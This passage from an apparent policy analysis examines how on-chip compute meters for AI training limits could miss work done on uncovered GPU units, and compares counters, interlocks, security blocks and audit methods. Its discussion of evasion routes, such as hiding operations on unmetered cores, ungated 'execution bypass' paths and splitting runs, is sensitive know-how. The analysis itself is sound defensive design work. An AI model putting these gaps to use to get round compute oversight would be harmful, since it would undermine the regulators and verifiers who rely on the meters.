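Let u be the uncovered capacity of one chip in operations per second, N the number of chips, T the time in seconds that the reading has to cover, and E the number of operations by which the reading may fall short. The coverage is good enough if

u · N · T ≤ E

Peak rates are the safe choice for u, because a verifier cannot know how well an operator's software will use the uncovered units.

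In this example, a rule limits training runs to 10^26 operations and tolerates a shortfall of 5 percent, or 5 × 10^24. The 5 percent is assumed because no law sets a tolerance for meters. The cluster has 25,000 H100s, and the verifier wants a reading for 100 days. The next table uses 134 trillion operations per second for the general-purpose cores (the H100's fp16 peak), 30 trillion for the texture units (the generous estimate) and 17 trillion for all the other small circuits together.

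| Units the meter covers | Uncovered capacity per chip (trillions per second) | Most that the cluster could hide in 100 days | Days until the gap reaches 5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | 181 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 13 |
| Tensor and general-purpose cores | 47 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 49 |
| Tensor cores, general-purpose cores and texture units | 17 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 136 |

A meter on the tensor cores alone fails, with a gap almost eight times the tolerance. The meter in the last row passes for 100 days but would fail after 136, so a rule that uses this standard must also specify the period each reading covers.

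The server's CPUs count against the same tolerance. Two Xeon 6980Ps for every eight GPUs could add 1.4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at peak, so even a perfect meter on the GPUs would fail the test unless the verifier metered the CPUs or the operator replaced them. Replacement CPUs without matrix units would add about 2.3 × 10^24. Together with the 17 trillion per chip, that comes to 6 percent, slightly over the tolerance. But nearly all of the 17 trillion belongs to circuits that cannot do a multiply-add. If the verifier left those out, only the control processors would be added to the CPUs' total, and the cluster would pass easily.

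On newer chips the result depends more on the length of the period. If a meter covered only the tensor cores, 25,000 Rubins could hide 2.8 × 10^25 operations on their general-purpose cores in 100 days. But at 40 percent of peak in fp8, the same chips would finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than a week, and in that time the general-purpose cores could add only about 2 percent. A tensor core meter would therefore be enough for a run with a known start and end, but not for a cluster whose use the operator left unexplained for 100 days.

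### The sum over all processing units in export rules

To work out u, a verifier needs the peak rate of every unit on the chip. US export rules already ask for something similar. In October 2023, the Commerce Department rewrote the entry that decides which AI chips need an export licence, and replaced its criteria with simpler ones, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The technical notes to the entry define a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP) as

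TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-adds per second) × (bit length)

The notes to the US export rules define a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as a sum over all its processing units, based on their theoretical maximum rate without sparsity. A TPP of 4,800 is enough to bring a chip under export controls on performance alone. For a product with several chips, exporters add up the TPP of each one, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations.

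The H100's tensor cores have a TPP of about 15,800 (989 trillion operations per second times 16 bits). Its general-purpose cores would add about 2,100, or 14 percent. Analysts usually quote 15,800 for the chip, which leaves out the general-purpose cores. This has done no harm, because either figure is far above the threshold.

The wording also covers more than accelerators. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that a CPU above the performance thresholds would need a licence, although the government does not seem to have had CPUs in mind. The Xeon 6980P has a TPP of roughly 4,200 at its base clock and 6,700 at its all-core clock, so whether it crosses the 4,800 threshold depends on which clock speed is used.

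The export measure describes what a chip could do, so it cannot replace a meter. But it does show that a government can define a total that includes all units, whatever the manufacturer calls them, and that manufacturers can calculate it. If manufacturers also had to report each unit's rate, a verifier could subtract the metered units' rates from the total to find the uncovered capacity.

A meter that leaves out a number format because nobody trains in it today could go out of date, as the formula the United States adopted for export controls in 2006 did. Until then, the United States rated computers by "composite theoretical performance". The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) criticised that older measure for its complicated way of adding up units and for including operations on short numbers, which it said brought no benefit to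 national security. The new formula counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI training now runs mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the export controls on AI chips that began in October 2022 had to count short formats again.

### A counter in every unit

The most direct design puts a counter at each arithmetic unit, with a separate count for each number format, and adds up the counts in protected logic. This covers every datapath that the designers connect, but they could overlook an addition like Nvidia's newer tensor pipeline.

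The counters would take up very little space. A 64-bit counter needs perhaps 3,000 transistors, so 20 of them in each of the H100's 132 blocks would use about 8 million, or 0.01 percent of the chip's 80 billion. Protecting the signals is harder, because each counter adds wires that someone could cut or alter. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, considers such tampering difficult to prevent in general and recommends taking several readings and checking that they agree. A mismatch would need a consequence, such as cancelling the rest of the chip's licence, or an attacker could keep trying.

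### One count at a shared point

Almost everything a GPU block does begins with an instruction, and each block on the H100 can start at most four per clock cycle. A counter placed where instructions start would cover the work of the tensor cores, general-purpose cores, special-function units and texture units. This is closer to complete mediation than a counter in every unit, because designers have only one place to monitor and a new unit cannot run unless its instructions pass through it.

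The counter would need a table that converts each type of instruction into operations, given the number format and how many threads are active. If an instruction is missing from the table, the meter can assume it performs as many operations as the chip's most productive instruction. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses anything not expressly allowed. An omission would then inflate an honest operator's count, giving the operator a reason to get the table corrected.

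A meter that counts instructions when a block issues them misses circuits that work without those instructions, such as control processors, video decoders and any circuits that do arithmetic inside the memory. On an H100, the control processors and decoders can together perform about 2.3 trillion operations per second. Over 100 days, 25,000 chips could use them to perform 5 × 10^23 uncounted operations, or 0.5 percent of the limit.

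Execution units also share the path to memory, but it is a poor place to count arithmetic because matrix products do much more arithmetic per byte than element-wise operations. Memory traffic is more useful as a cross-check on the other counts.

### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne's "interlock" is a component that the guarantee processor can read, placed on the route by which data and programs enter the chip. It could be part of the accelerator's main die, a small die beside it, part of the memory, or a modified network card. Because the interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, its designers need to know less about the chip's internals.

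The closer the interlock sits to the arithmetic, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 trillion bytes per second with its memory, 900 billion with neighbouring GPUs and 128 billion with the rest of the server. The interlock would also encrypt data that leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes 75 simple operations per byte. At that rate, encrypting the memory traffic would take the equivalent of 11 percent of the H100's 8-bit capacity, compared with 3 percent for the links between GPUs and 0.5 percent for the link to the server.

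The interlocks could keep a joint tally for a whole cluster. After a restart that clears the chip's memory, each interlock begins a session with its own identifier and a count of zero. It keeps a log with one entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds. When it sends data to another accelerator, it sends the log too. The receiver adds any entries missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for accelerators that appear in both.

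Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. With separate entries, A can identify 2,000 of the incoming operations as its own and count them only once. The log for a cluster of a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators regularly exchange.

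An operator could still split a large run into smaller ones and carry the partly trained model from one session to the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding such data back for months. If each session were limited to 10^26 operations and each restart took three months, a run of 10^27 would need at least 30 months.

All of this makes the sum across chips reliable, but it assumes each chip's own count is correct. Petrie and Aarne suggest three sources for that count: performance counters, the chip's program code, and power use. Each has gaps. Nvidia's current monitoring fields leave out the texture units and some smaller circuits, and a power meter can miss a lot of work.

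Program code is the most promising source, because the programs for every unit in a block must enter through the interlock. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator starts about ten programs per second and that a kilobyte can describe each one. That is 10 kilobytes per second for one accelerator but a gigabyte per second for 100,000, so each interlock would have to summarise its own log. The number of operations may also depend on the data, as when a program repeats a step until a result is good enough. No general method can predict this from the code, so the interlock would have to count operations while the program runs.

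The count also depends on the accelerator running the programs as written. The guarantee processor could check this by recomputing random samples of the results. A correct sample shows that the chip did the declared work, but it doesn't rule out additional, undeclared work.

If the interlock is a network card, programs that the server's own CPU sends to the GPU do not pass through it. The card would have to read them from the GPU's memory, which network cards can do. Ansari also notes that a single guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has worked out how much routing all the chip's traffic through one would slow the chip.

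### Switching off or slowing the uncovered units

A manufacturer could disable some units so that the meter doesn't need to count them. Training doesn't use texture units, so an AI company would lose nothing if they were switched off. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent for chips with locked features. Ansari compares it to a proposed licence that would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1 percent of its speed. A manufacturer could also disable the matrix units in a server's CPUs if the operator does not need them.

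The general-purpose cores are a harder case, because training needs them for softmax, normalisation and the weight update. In the 25,000-chip example, 23 trillion operations per second can go uncovered on each H100 before the total exceeds the tolerance. If the small circuits take up 17 trillion of that, the general-purpose cores would have to stay below 6 trillion, less than 5 percent of their peak. An honest run needs less than that on average, because the tensor cores do about 400 trillion operations per second at 40 percent of peak, and the element-wise share is 0.14 to 1 percent, or 0.6 to 4 trillion.

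But a chip can enforce a limit on the average only by counting operations, which requires the meter that the limit was meant to replace. Permanently slowing the cores needs no counter, but it would slow the element-wise steps, which already take up much of an honest run, and make the chip unsuitable for scientific simulation.

### Filling the uncovered units with tasks

Another option is to give the uncovered units work whose results the verifier can check. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested a version of this for cases in which the verifier trusts neither the server nor the GPU. The verifier sends a task containing fresh random numbers, then checks both the answer and the time it took. They designed four tasks:

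- products of random matrices with 32,768 rows, for the tensor cores
- long chains of squarings of very large integers, for the general-purpose cores
- a hash function that needs a lot of memory, for the general-purpose cores and the memory
- a hash over a 60-gigabyte block of random data that has to stay in the GPU's own memory

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra cores cannot speed up a chain. Freivalds' algorithm can check the matrix products by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers and comparing the results. Five rounds take about 2,000 times fewer operations than computing the product. If the columns contain only zeros and ones, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

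The tasks were sensitive to the units they were meant to test. On an older T4 GPU, the squaring chains slowed down when a language model competed for the general-purpose cores. On an H100, the matrix products slowed down when a model was using the tensor cores, and larger models slowed them down more. The 60-gigabyte test took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory, a difference a verifier could easily detect.

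In ten-minute tests, the tasks that ran continuously substantially raised power consumption and reduced the models' output in tokens per second. The 60-gigabyte test barely affected power or speed, but it occupied three quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of use and did not set thresholds or measure error rates.

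Filling the general-purpose cores with tasks would use too much power to be practical. To hold hidden work below 6 trillion operations per second on an H100, the tasks would have to occupy those cores more than 95 percent of the time. At the 19.5 picojoules per fp32 operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured, a full load on these cores would draw 380 of an A100's 400 watts, leaving little for the tensor cores. Occasional tasks at random times are more practical, and could reveal that the general-purpose cores are busy on a chip that the operator has declared idle.

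### Gating the arithmetic

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes to stop unlicensed arithmetic instead of only recording it. The design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential circuit, such as an adder or a switch that directs data left or right. Each block has an allowance of operations that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the circuit stops.

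To request a licence, the block generates a random number, and the regulator signs it. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, so it holds no secret that an attacker could steal. Each licence allows a limited amount of work, approved in advance. If the blocks cover the whole chip, the chip can't do more work than the regulator has licensed, and nobody has to read a meter.

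Petrie lists the coverage problem as a threat to this design and calls it "execution bypass": an attacker could rewrite a program to use only pathways without a security block. The countermeasure is to audit the physical chip layout and confirm that several blocks gate every path that computes or routes data. Without such an audit, having thousands of blocks offers little protection, because an attacker who finds an ungated path does not have to disable any of them, let alone do so without damaging the chip. If all the blocks were in the tensor cores, the general-purpose cores of an H100 could still do 134 trillion operations per second.

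Blocks on the data switches would help, because every unit needs data, including units nobody thought to list. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Petrie estimates from published circuit sizes that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100.

The next table applies the 25,000-chip example to each design. The percentages are calculations from peak rates.

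| Design | Largest remaining gap | Share of 10^26 that the cluster could hide in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Counters in the tensor and general-purpose cores and texture units | Small fixed-purpose circuits | 3.7% |
| Count at instruction issue | Video decoders and control processors | 0.5% |
| Interlock that reads Nvidia's current counters | Texture units | About 10% |
| Interlock that reads program code | Video decoders and control processors | 0.5%, if the chip runs programs as written |
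| Texture units off, general-purpose cores capped at 6 trillion | Small fixed-purpose circuits | 5% by design |
| Random checkable tasks | Work between tasks | Unknown |
| Security blocks | Any ungated path | Depends on the layout |

### How to check that no datapath is missing

Every percentage in the table depends on the chip matching its description. A verifier can test this in four ways, and each finds different mistakes.

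In a design review, a reviewer reads the hardware description, the code from which engineers generate a chip's circuits, and traces every arithmetic circuit to a counter. Searching for "arithmetic units" might miss texture units and cache adders, so it is safer to start from the registers and memory and ask which circuits can write a computed number there. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the design of the monitoring mechanism but nothing else about the chip. This would let outsiders confirm that a counter counts correctly, but not that the counters cover every arithmetic circuit, since any uncounted circuit would be in the part that stays secret.

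Formal verification software can prove that a circuit has a certain property in every state it can reach. For a compute meter, a useful property would be that some counter goes up whenever a computed result enters the registers. If the designers forgot to connect a unit, the proof would fail. Proofs become much harder as circuits grow, and O'Gara and colleagues consider them most feasible for small components, so the proof would have to concentrate on the entrances to the registers and leave out most of the GPU. O'Gara and colleagues also point to Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on CPUs that exploited gaps between the layers of a design. Similarly, a proof about the circuits would not show that the firmware cannot switch the counters off.

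A tester can run a program that uses a single unit and compare the meter's count with the known answer. For example, a billion multiply-adds on the general-purpose cores should raise the count by two billion. The tester can repeat this for every instruction and number format in the manual without access to the chip's design. This misses any instruction the manual does not list, so the tester can also try unlisted instruction codes while measuring the chip's power. If the power rises as it does during arithmetic but the count does not change, the chip probably has a datapath without a counter.

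**Imaging.** A laboratory can take a chip apart layer by layer, photograph it and compare the pictures with the approved layout. Petrie recommends this for a random sample of manufactured chips, to catch changes that someone made in the factory. If a datapath is missing from the meter by design, the flaw is in every chip and one good set of images is enough to find it. Tampering with individual chips requires a larger sample. If a share p of the chips has been altered, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

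1 − (1 − p)^n

In the 25,000-chip cluster, an operator would have to hide all the fp16 work of about 585 H100s to exceed the tolerance in 100 days. That is 2.3 percent of the chips, and a sample of about 130 would have a 95 percent chance of including one. If the hidden work ran in fp8, which is twice as fast, half as many chips would be enough, so the sample would have to be twice as large. Imaging destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each the smaller sample would cost about $4 million in hardware.

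Finding a small change in the pictures is the difficult part. O'Gara and colleagues observe that large chips with many metal layers are harder to attack, but that their complexity also makes malicious circuits harder for defenders to find.

### Objections

Design secrecy is the most serious obstacle to an audit. Chip companies treat their layouts as trade secrets, and O'Gara and colleagues accept that publishing too much could help people steal designs or get around security features. A national regulator could send reviewers to work at the manufacturer under a duty of confidentiality and publish only a list of datapaths and their counters. Governments already certify the physical security of cryptographic hardware whose makers reveal little about its defences. Rival states are likely to be less willing to accept each other's reviewers. They could use test programs and imaging, which need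 no help from the manufacturer, although imaging would be much slower without an approved layout for comparison.

Chip area is a weaker objection. Petrie and Aarne guess that companies would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent ordinarily and 5 percent if regulation required it. A security block design that takes 0.5 percent of the chip fits within either figure, and plain counters would need far less. Extra circuits can also slow a chip if they add delay to its slowest signal paths, so Petrie would place the blocks on paths where a small delay does no harm. For designs that can stop a chip, false alarms could be a bigger problem than area. If each chip halted by mistake once every ten years, a cluster of 25,000 chips would have about seven halts a day.

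Each new generation of chips also needs a new audit, and the number of designs to examine is growing as companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI develop their own chips. O'Gara and colleagues see an advantage in short product cycles, because attackers have to start again whenever the hardware changes. Auditors have to start again too. A standard counter that manufacturers reused from one generation to the next would limit each new audit to what had changed around it. This favours counting at instruction issue, where covering a new unit mostly means adding entries to the table.

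The remaining objection is that nobody has built such a meter, as Ansari's survey found. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype for their system, but it measures power rather than counting operations. They estimate that once a manufacturer starts work, chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the others at the frontier of AI development.

Petrie's 2024 design is a simpler meter that could come sooner. It has the chip count clock cycles, which all AI chips can do, and he estimates that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months. Multiplying the chip's running time by its total peak rate gives an upper limit on the computation done, regardless of which units did it, though this limit would be far above what an honest operator's chips actually did.
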